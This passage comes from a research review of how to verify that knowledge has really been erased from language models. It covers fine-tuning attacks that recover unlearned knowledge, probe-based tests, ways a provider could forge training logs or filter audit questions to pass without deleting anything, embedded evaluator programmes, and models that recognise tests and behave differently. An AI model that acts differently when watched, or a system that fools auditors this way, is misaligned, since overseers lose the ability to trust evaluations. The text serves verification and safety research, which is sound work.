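Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. It never took more than 16 updates or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The training text included biology papers, so some of the gain could be new learning, but one update is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood fine-tuning, but the model's conversation score shows that it could barely write.

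These results are also useful for models that the public can reach only through prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of them. A verifier with access to the weights can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might extract. Milder tampering, such as deleting small weights or fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompt attacks.

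The 65 models are not independent, because they all come from one original model and most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. The estimate also fails for five of them, so it is a useful warning but not a guarantee.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why recovery is so quick. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest. In their measurements, unlearning mostly changed the activations along the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning reversed those changes most easily. A simplified model of training gives the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T_r$ fine-tuning steps undo:

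$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, it takes a hundred times as many steps to undo the same share. CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update, while MCU removes them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Both push the change into directions that are slow to recover.

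By this formula, a model that resists a short fine-tuning run may only be recovering slowly, in which case a longer run would eventually restore the concept. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the fine-tuning signals along the minor directions cancel out across examples, so even unlimited training would not reliably rebuild those directions. A verifier can check this for a particular model by training for longer and seeing whether accuracy levels off.

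### Similar wording matters more than a similar topic

Fine-tuning can bring back erased facts even when the training data are about something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery depends more on the form of the training sentences than on whether their topic is related to the erased facts. Related topics had been a common explanation.

The researchers used TOFU's invented authors and a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned about all of them. After making the model unlearn ten authors, they tested whether it could name an author from a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where one was born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test questions, with names as the answers, but about authors the model was supposed to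 remember.

With all three unlearning methods, the questions in the same form restored more of the names than the questions about the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the questions in the same form restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the names the model had to produce. The questions in the same form couldn't have taught the model those names, so any names it recovered from them must have come from the weights.

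Fine-tuning probably brings the names back because TOFU's answers repeat the same phrases. Yoon and colleagues measured how unlikely each part of an answer had become and found that unlearning suppressed the stock phrasing more than the names. Fine-tuning on the same phrasing restored it, and the names came back with it. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the phrasing and the names more evenly. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back.

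Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in BLUR, an earlier benchmark that had suggested the topic of the fine-tuning data was the main cause of recovery. BLUR fine-tuned for a fixed number of passes through datasets of different sizes, so the larger datasets produced more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored the knowledge about as well as text about the books.

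A verifier who fine-tunes only on related documents could therefore miss knowledge that fine-tuning on questions in the right form would recover. Deeb and Roger's method avoids this because $T$ and $V$ have the same format.

### Knowledge in parts the eraser did not change

A verifier can also look for remaining knowledge in the weights without any training. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with what it calls concept vectors. Each unit in an MLP layer has a vector of weights, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the unit's activation. Multiplying that vector by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into word scores shows which words the vector promotes. If the top words were "Hogwarts", "wizard" and "Dumbledore", the vector would evidently hold something about Harry Potter.

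Hong and colleagues found such vectors for hundreds of concepts in two open models and compared them before and after unlearning. Existing methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly prevented the model from using them. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. An unchanged concept vector is good evidence that knowledge remains, but a changed one is much weaker evidence of removal because the same knowledge may also be stored elsewhere.

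One such place is the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector before the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) split these vectors into parts shared by small groups of tokens, found the parts related to a concept and subtracted them. They tested this method alone and combined with methods that change only MLP layers, using 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept.

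The results for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B come close to a controlled comparison. After unlearning, accuracy was 22.2% with the embedding edit and 22.8% without it, too close for this score to distinguish the two models. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 47% with the edit and 70% without it. The fine-tuning paragraphs may have taught both models some of the answers, but both received the same training, so new learning can't easily explain the 23-point difference.

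The experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how a relearning test can miss knowledge that remains in a model. Gemma normally uses one table both to read tokens and to score its output. Suslik and colleagues edited only the input copy and left the original numbers in the output copy. They point out that someone who knew this could use the output copy to restore the input copy. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the edit therefore removed nothing from the weights as a whole, but ordinary fine-tuning still recovered less with the edit than without it.

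In very small networks, researchers can check such conclusions against the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise when every input variable in at least one of several groups was true. Each group stands for a concept, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights. They erased one group with three methods, then fine-tuned the networks either on examples of that group or only on examples of the others. They counted the erased group as recovered if the network recognised it 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data.

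| Eraser | Change in the group's pattern (cosine distance) | Passes to recover, trained on the erased group | Runs that recovered, trained only on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | 0% |

This eraser subtracts a task vector, which is the change in weights produced by training on a concept. Distillation trains a separate network to copy the original's answers, here only on inputs that don't involve the erased group. Cosine distance is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones.

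Gradient ascent and the task vector left the erased pattern almost untouched, even though the networks had stopped recognising the group. Only for distillation do the recovery times suggest that the knowledge is really gone. The distilled network's distance of about 1 is less informative, because a separately trained network that had learned to recognise the group might also arrange its units differently.

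Kodama and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the other groups moved the weights almost exactly along the line on which erasure had moved them. Between 96% and 100% of the average change lay along that line, compared with an average of about 42% for a random change in a group of four variables. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original pattern rather than just disturb the weights at random. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the percentages were nearly as high for groups they had not erased. A general strengthening of all the patterns might therefore give much the same result.

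### Models too damaged to relearn

A model can also fail to relearn an erased concept because unlearning has ruined the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same brief fine-tuning on 50 documents about the erased subjects. They had already sorted the models by how much unlearning had changed the weights' sensitivity to different kinds of text, and this measurement partly predicted how much each model would recover.

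| Effect of unlearning | Models | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large for the erased subjects, small for general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large for general text too | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

Fine-tuning restored no accuracy in the first three models because they had lost almost none. The last three regained almost none because they no longer worked. Their perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text was a hundred to a thousand times that of the original model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so this is severe damage. If the models were ranked only by how little accuracy fine-tuning restored, these six would come out best.

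Ataee and Triantafillou used only one learning rate and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. So if a damaged model fails to relearn under one setting, that is weak evidence that its knowledge is gone. Zhou ran into the same problem while trying to make models forget facts completely. One procedure made models that had learned a fact behave almost like models that hadn't, but Zhou excluded it because it did so only by reducing both to guessing and raising perplexity to about 1,900.

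### How a model without the knowledge relearns

A reference model that never had the knowledge shows how much of the improvement is new learning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) made this comparison under conditions that strongly favoured erasure. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half of them from material to be forgotten, and trained a reference model only on the other half. They then trained the first model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities. Matching those probabilities is close to the best result that training on outputs could achieve.

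Next they fine-tuned both models for 500 steps on the material to be forgotten. The model that had once known the material learned it significantly faster. Both received the same data, so new learning can't explain the difference. Evidently, that model's weights still held something useful, even after it had been made to match the outputs of a model that never had the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy that fits the results from the toy networks. They train a network from random weights to copy the outputs of the unlearned model. The copy learns the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, because it never had the old weights. This takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning.

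A model may relearn erased facts faster because those facts survived or because it is generally familiar with the subject. Zhou's experiment separates these explanations for single facts. One group of models learned the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A second saw both words in other sentences but never the fact itself, and a third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on about 3,000 unrelated facts, which made them forget part of what they had learned. Only the first group had an advantage in relearning the correct fact. Before relearning, these models still gave the right answer a somewhat higher probability, but their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

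For large models, the closest thing to a reference is the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which have 6.9 billion weights. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times what existing methods applied after training can withstand. The unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison regained most of their accuracy in 16 steps. The models, data and step sizes differ, so the ratio of the step counts means little, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the unlearned models still had most of the knowledge.

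### A fair relearning test

These experiments suggest a procedure that a verifier could use for most kinds of factual knowledge:

1. **Choose independent facts.** Remove duplicates and anything that follows from another item. Divide the rest into a training set, a set for choosing settings and a test set.
2. **Match the format.** Train and test on questions of the same form, and use a form that the eraser did not train on.
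3. **Fine-tune three models in the same way.** These are the unlearned model, the original and a reference model that never learned the facts. If no such reference exists, fine-tune the original on invented facts of the same kind and test it on others. This shows how far guessing and the choice of settings can raise the score.
4. **Set the budget in updates.** Passes through the data are a poor unit because datasets differ in size. Score the models regularly and continue until accuracy stops rising.
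5. **Search for the best learning rate separately for each model.** Unlearning can change which rate works best. Try both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and use the second set of facts to choose between them.
6. **Report more than the recovery.** Include each model's accuracy before fine-tuning and a measure of its general abilities.

The fifth step matters most when an eraser's designers have tried to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with one such method, RepNoise, and needed an unusually wide search over learning rates and training lengths to reach the same accuracy as from fine-tuning the original model. LoRA is worth including because it takes little compute and because Yoon and colleagues found that it brought back erased names faster than full fine-tuning.

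With a reference model, the recovery rate no longer needs an assumed chance level:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

All three accuracies are measured on the test set after fine-tuning. The rate is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the reference model, which never had the knowledge, and 1 if it does as well as the original. The rate also corrects for clues in the answer options, such as their length, because the reference model can learn to use those clues too.

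The test needs many facts. Deeb and Roger tested on two splits, or 314 answers, which leaves each accuracy uncertain by up to 5.5 points either way. Using each of the five splits in turn as the test set would give 785 answers and reduce this to 3.5 points. Even then, if the original scored 70% and the reference 30%, the recovery rate would be uncertain by about nine percentage points, before counting the uncertainty in those two scores.

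## Why the test must be independent of the eraser

An eraser usually comes out of a search for a low score on some test, such as a probe's accuracy. Running that test again afterwards mostly confirms that the search worked. To find out whether the concept is gone, a verifier needs a check that the eraser's builder did not optimise. Such a check can be independent in four ways:

1. **Data.** The builder never used the test examples to fit, tune or choose the eraser.
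2. **Probe.** The verifier trains new probes on the erased representation, including some from families that the eraser never trained against.
3. **Measure.** The test includes at least one quantity that played no part in building the eraser.
4. **Interest.** The verifier gains nothing from a pass, and the builder cannot decide which results become public.

If any one of these is missing, the test can wrongly indicate that the concept is gone. The simplest case is reused data. A linear probe scores exactly at chance on the examples used to fit LEACE, even if it could learn the concept from new ones.

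### Old probes and new ones

A probe trained before an edit can give badly wrong results afterward. Simai and colleagues found this with steering, which changes a concept's value instead of removing it. They trained a probe to tell toxic prompts from harmless ones by the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and then used activation addition, a standard steering method, to make toxic prompts look harmless. The frozen probe classified 99.4% of the steered toxic prompts as harmless. But new probes trained on the steered activations told the two groups apart every time, up from 86.8% of the time before steering. The steering had presumably moved the two groups differently, which made them easier to separate.

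Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed early on, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, that an eraser that trains against a probe can create the same illusion. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative. Its encoder turned each tweet into a vector, which a small classifier then labelled. The concept to remove was the writer's race, for which the dataset used dialect as a proxy. The groups were of equal size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

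They removed the concept by adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict race from the vector. The encoder received the adversary's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. They found the same pattern with other concepts and with a network that predicted whether a tweet mentions another user:

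| Network's task | Concept | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was near 50% in every row. For gender, adversarial training had removed less than two of the ten points of leakage, but anyone who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that it had removed all ten.

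A likely cause is that the encoder changes with every update, so the adversary never finishes learning from a fixed set of vectors. The encoder only has to fool the current version of the adversary. But Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it time to train alone, and neither helped. They also found that the tweets for which new classifiers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words. Those words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information in them.

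The erasure failed even on the tweets used to train the encoder. New classifiers trained on 90% of the adversary's training tweets could still recover the information from the other 10%, with accuracy between 58.1% and 64.3%.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, heavier weights on the adversary's signal, and several adversaries at once. For race and sentiment, the best result was 54.8%, with five adversaries, but a network trained against ten could no longer learn its main task. On data where race and sentiment were associated, larger adversaries gave worse results. The new classifier scored 60.6% when the network had been trained against the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% when it had been trained against the larger ones.

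Their new classifier had the same design as the adversary, so the experiment isolates the effect of training a fresh probe. A different type of probe may find even more of the erased concept. When Simai and colleagues erased race from two sets of tweets, a nearest-neighbours probe found more on one of them.

### A measure that stopped working as a target

A measure can also stop being useful when a builder trains against it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether one measure predicts how much an unlearned model will recover, and then whether lowering it makes a model recover less.

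Their measure, J-Access, looks for forgotten names in a model's middle layers. It uses TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and works as follows:

1. Put a question to the unlearned model that points to a forgotten author without giving the name. Keep the question only if the model does not produce the name either.
2. Take the activations from a band of middle-to-late layers.
3. Convert each activation vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.
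4. Count a hit if any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, at any of the chosen layers and positions.

The conversion in step 3 needs care. A model turns its last activations into token scores by multiplying them by an output matrix $W_U$. Applying that matrix directly to a middle layer assumes that both layers represent information in the same coordinates, and unlearning may upset this. Song and colleagues therefore first estimate what the later layers would do to the vector. They measure how much a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the activations $h_T$ at a later layer, and average this over ordinary text:

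$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad \text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. The result, called the Jacobian lens, is a linear approximation of the remaining layers.

Even a model that never learned about an author will produce some hits by chance, so Song and colleagues rescale the share of questions with a hit in the same way as the recovery rate in the previous section. A score of 1 means the names are as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means they are no more accessible than in a reference model trained without the forgotten authors.

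Song and colleagues applied this to 398 publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned using eight methods. The hit rate was above the reference model's in 85% of them, though about half would exceed it by chance if unlearning had worked perfectly. After a correction for the number of tests, 73% were significantly above it. The median score was 0.69. The median for each method ranged from 0.00 for NPO, which trains a model to disfavour the forgotten answers, to 1.00 for a method that trains it to say it doesn't know.

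They then fine-tuned a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others, with the reference model as a control. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose to at least half of the original model's. The correlations below compare rankings and run from −1 to 1:

| J-Access before fine-tuning, compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Answers revived, beyond those in the reference model | 0.35 |
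| The same, among models unlearned with the same method | 0.45 |
| The same, among models that had passed a behavioural test | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning steps needed to recover | −0.70 |

The score therefore predicts fairly well how quickly a model recovers, but less well how much it recovers. A variant that also looked for words from the answers did better, with a correlation of 0.71 among models unlearned with the same method. The 0.18 is a limitation because a verifier most needs a warning about models whose outputs already look clean.

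J-Access could not identify which facts would return. Its AUROC for separating revived answers from the rest ranged from 0.504 to 0.555 across versions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer before fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, that fine-tuning on a few authors reopens it, and that the details of the fine-tuning determine which other facts return.

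In the last experiment, they made a low J-Access score part of the unlearning objective, using three penalty strengths with three training runs at each. They compared the results with models not trained against the score. As a separate check, they used the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which swaps activations between runs to estimate how deeply the knowledge has been removed. A higher UDS indicates deeper removal.

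| Model | J-Access | UDS | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

Training against J-Access lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but recovery rose by about ten percentage points and UDS hardly changed. The models had learned to keep the names out of the places where the lens is applied. In the other models, a very low score did coincide with very little recovery.

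The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because each setting had only three runs and the penalty also reduced the models' general usefulness from 0.53 to 0.47. A different penalty might delete more. Still, a builder who reported only the J-Access scores would have presented the worst of the three versions as the best. Models with similar scores can also regain very different shares of the answers. The model without a penalty scored 0.67 and regained 28%, while the shallow gradient-difference models scored 0.62 and regained 80%.

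### Training on HSIC and testing with HSIC

Erasers that minimise HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, run a similar risk. Simai and colleagues train their eraser to lower HSIC between the erased vectors and the concept, then test the result with HSIC on held-out data. Training uses a fast approximation and the test uses an exact calculation, but both rely on a Gaussian kernel. An eraser could learn to hide the concept at the distance scales where this kernel is most sensitive and leave it readable at others.

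That makes the test lenient. Passing it is weak evidence of independence, because the eraser was trained to pass. But the test rejected independence on both sets of tweets despite that training, which is strong evidence of leakage.

Simai and colleagues also used several families of probe, and an eraser that hid the concept only from HSIC would be unlikely to hide it from all of them. This is a good defence of such erasers, but the families are not equally independent of HSIC. A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way HSIC does, so it adds less evidence than nearest neighbours or boosted trees would.

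A probe can also lose its independence if the builder uses its scores to choose an eraser. Simai and colleagues used a neural network's scores to choose among random seeds, which may have favoured erasers that do well against networks. This could be why a nearest-neighbour probe found more leakage than a network on two of the three datasets, although ordinary differences between probes could also explain the gap.

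### Passing a known test without deleting anything

The builders discussed so far have been honest, but a company that wants to keep the knowledge, or to avoid the cost of removing it, can deliberately try to pass the test without erasing anything. In their survey of verification methods, Xue and colleagues consider how a provider who controls the whole training process could deceive an auditor. They study the deletion of particular training examples, but much of their analysis also applies to concepts.

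In one check, the provider retrains the model without the deleted data and gives the auditor a log of the weights at each step and the examples behind each update. The auditor repeats the updates and checks that the resulting weights match the logged ones within a tolerance and that no deleted example appears in the log.

A provider can forge such a log without retraining anything. For each original update that used a batch $d$ containing deleted examples, it finds a permitted batch $\tilde d$ that would have changed the weights $w$ almost identically:

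$$\lVert g(w,d)-g(w,\tilde d)\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the update. It then writes $\tilde d$ in the log. Xue and colleagues report forgeries with differences as small as $10^{-6}$. A cheaper version swaps each deleted example for the most similar permitted one of the same class, and passes at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$. The auditor can't simply demand an exact match, because training involves randomness. A log that passes therefore shows how the weights could have arisen, which may not be how they did.

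Tests of behaviour are easier to cheat. Xue and colleagues describe three ways:

- If the auditor uses specially made inputs to trigger a telltale response, the provider can train the model not to respond, or filter those inputs out before they reach it.
- If the auditor tries to infer from the outputs whether the model saw certain data, the provider can clip the outputs or add noise during training.
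- If the auditor expects performance on the deleted data to drop, the provider can use misleading training data to produce the drop.

To make a concept seem erased, the provider could fine-tune the model to fail a published list of questions, or put a filter on its server that recognises them. Neither would remove the knowledge. A verifier can defeat the first trick by asking questions the provider has not seen, and the second by running the model outside the provider's server.

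Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can make logs much harder to forge, but Xue and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for large models at present. Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider ran the stated procedure. Testers would still need probes and relearning tests to check whether that procedure removes a concept.

### What access a verifier needs

These failures suggest what a verifier should ask for. The first three items make the tests possible, and the others protect their independence:

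- the activations at every layer, with the eraser switched on
- a copy of the erased model to fine-tune
- the original model and, if one exists, a reference model that never learned the concept
- a full list of the data, probes and scores that the builder used, including those used only to choose between versions
- a way to confirm that the tested model is the one in use
- the right to publish the results and to say what the verifier could not test

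The list of probes and scores is easy to overlook, but without it nobody can tell from the finished model which measures are still unused. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case against testing only the final version of a model, as outside evaluators often did until recently. It argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, so evaluators should work inside the company.

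Two leading AI companies have begun to allow this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

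OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside the company with "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

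OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement does not meet that promise.

The stated aims of these programmes are to assess risk, alignment and safeguards, so a check on an erased concept would need more specific terms. "Employee-like" access might let a verifier see how a company built its eraser, but an ordinary employee may not be allowed to copy a model's weights and fine-tune them. A verifier should therefore get written permission to do both.

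Giving evaluators access is easier than ensuring they have no stake in the result. Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled funding system and no standard for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

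A verifier can have social as well as financial ties to the developer it checks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that comparable ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. This objection is strongest when a verdict depends on judgement and weaker when the verifier publishes the code, data and scores, because a sceptic with the same access can then repeat the test.

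However, once a test is published, developers can train the next eraser against it. They can do the same if evaluators inside their company share tests with them. A verifier can limit this problem by keeping some questions and measures private until the result is final, then publishing them and preparing new ones for the next model.

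## What a passed test supports in a safety argument

Even a test that the eraser's builder never saw covers only some predictors on some data, but people usually want a conclusion about a whole system in use. A safety case is a structured argument for such a conclusion, with evidence for each step. A passed erasure test normally belongs in what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system cannot cause the harm because it lacks the ability.

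Getting from "the system passed the test" to "the system is safe in this respect" takes five premises:

1. The labels in the test capture the concept that matters.
2. The tested predictors find nothing on the tested data.
3. The deployed model and its adversaries can read no more than those predictors can.
4. The harm requires the concept.
5. The concept will not return through context, tools or further training.

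The test is direct evidence only that the tested predictors found nothing. Everything else in the list needs evidence of its own.

### Where the argument can break

A test can find only what its labels describe. A model could fail every WMDP question and still help someone with a laboratory step that the questions don't cover. A verifier can check the labels against a second measure of the concept that other people made with a different method. For hazardous knowledge, this could mean checking whether models that score higher on the questions also give more help with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

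If the probes find nothing, the concept may be gone, but the verifier may also have had too little data or trained the probes badly. The best support for a safety argument is an upper confidence limit on leakage that is below the preset bound, obtained with probes that have detected a deliberately planted leak.

An adversary can choose a predictor after studying the eraser, and the model's later layers also act as a predictor, one that no verifier designed. A proof that the erased representation is statistically independent of the concept would cover all such predictors, provided they have no other source of information about the concept. Without such a proof, the verifier should have more access and computing power than the adversary. Fine-tuning attacks are therefore useful tests even for a model that the public can only prompt.

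A model may be able to cause the harm without the erased concept. Barrett and colleagues discuss a safety case for cyberattacks that makes two claims, that the system gives attackers no help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Erasing every known attack technique would support the first claim, but a model that reasons well about software might still find a new weakness. The safety argument therefore needs experts who can identify a step with no substitute, and tests of the whole harmful task with and without the erased knowledge.

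Finally, a concept can be completely absent and still be easy to put back. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a very small model. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct label is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. If the developer releases it with $a=0$, the output is always zero and carries no information about the label. Fine-tuning minimises the loss $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a=0$ is $-1$. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives $a=1$, and the model is always right. Any measure of information at release that gives this model a perfect score therefore cannot guarantee slow recovery.

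If the fine-tuning examples supplied the answer, the model learned something new and the erasure was genuine. A safety argument still has to cover new learning, because the harm is the same wherever the model got the knowledge. The relevant evidence is a set of recovery attempts with stated budgets, including attempts that use only documents in the prompt or a search tool.

Because all five premises have to hold, small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of the cyber argument and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. If the five premises were independent, 90% confidence in each would give only 59% confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily justify such precise figures, but they suggest that several different lines of argument for the same claim might help. Even rough figures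 are useful for finding the premise that most needs work.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could look safe in every test, so evaluators would like to remove this awareness before testing.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, tried to use steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. They first trained a model on documents saying that it uses Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test. Further training reinforced this behavior. Steering then made the model write code as if it were deployed, even with the cue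 in the prompt.

This result supports the claim that the steered model does not use the concept, at least when deciding whether to write type hints. The vector might only have suppressed type hints, but that is less likely because Hua and colleagues built it from the original model, before the extra training. The result does not support the claim that no probe can read the concept. In Simai and colleagues' work, new probes could still detect toxic prompts after steering.

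Evaluators often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its reasoning mentions the test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In each, a linear probe at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. However, a second language model, used as a judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted the judge's score. A probe could therefore detect something related to the concept of being tested even though the outputs rarely showed it. Exactly what the probe detected is less certain, because benchmark prompts and users' messages differ in many ways besides their purpose.

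*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open models it surveyed. When a model trained to change its behaviour under test was steered towards recognising a test, it behaved more as it does under test, without a matching increase in stated awareness. These results support none of the four claims about erasure, but they are evidence against assuming that a model doesn't use a concept just because its outputs don't mention it.

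The same work gives a reason to repeat such experiments on each new model. Only one of four steering strategies from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models carried over to Kimi-K2.5, another company's model. That strategy changed harmfulness as well as awareness.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ranked the 1.77 million MLP neurons of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, by how much each neuron's activation differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activations from the rest of the reasoning. On a benchmark whose prompts contained eight cues that the model was being tested, stated awareness of the test fell from 18.7% of responses to 2.7% with 1,000 neurons fixed and to 0.3% with 30,000. Each of the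 100 tasks was run three times, so these rates correspond to 56, 8 and 1 of 300 responses.

That is good evidence that the outputs no longer state the concept. This experiment had no control with random neurons, but changing random neurons had little effect on stated awareness in the main experiments, and the edit caused no large loss of general ability.

The evidence for the other claims is weaker. Feng and colleagues measured awareness with a separate probe, which had an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out examples. Before the model began to reason, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the reduction could therefore come from general disturbance. The probe was also frozen, so a new probe trained on the edited activations might still detect the concept. These experiments did not test whether awareness returns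 after further training.

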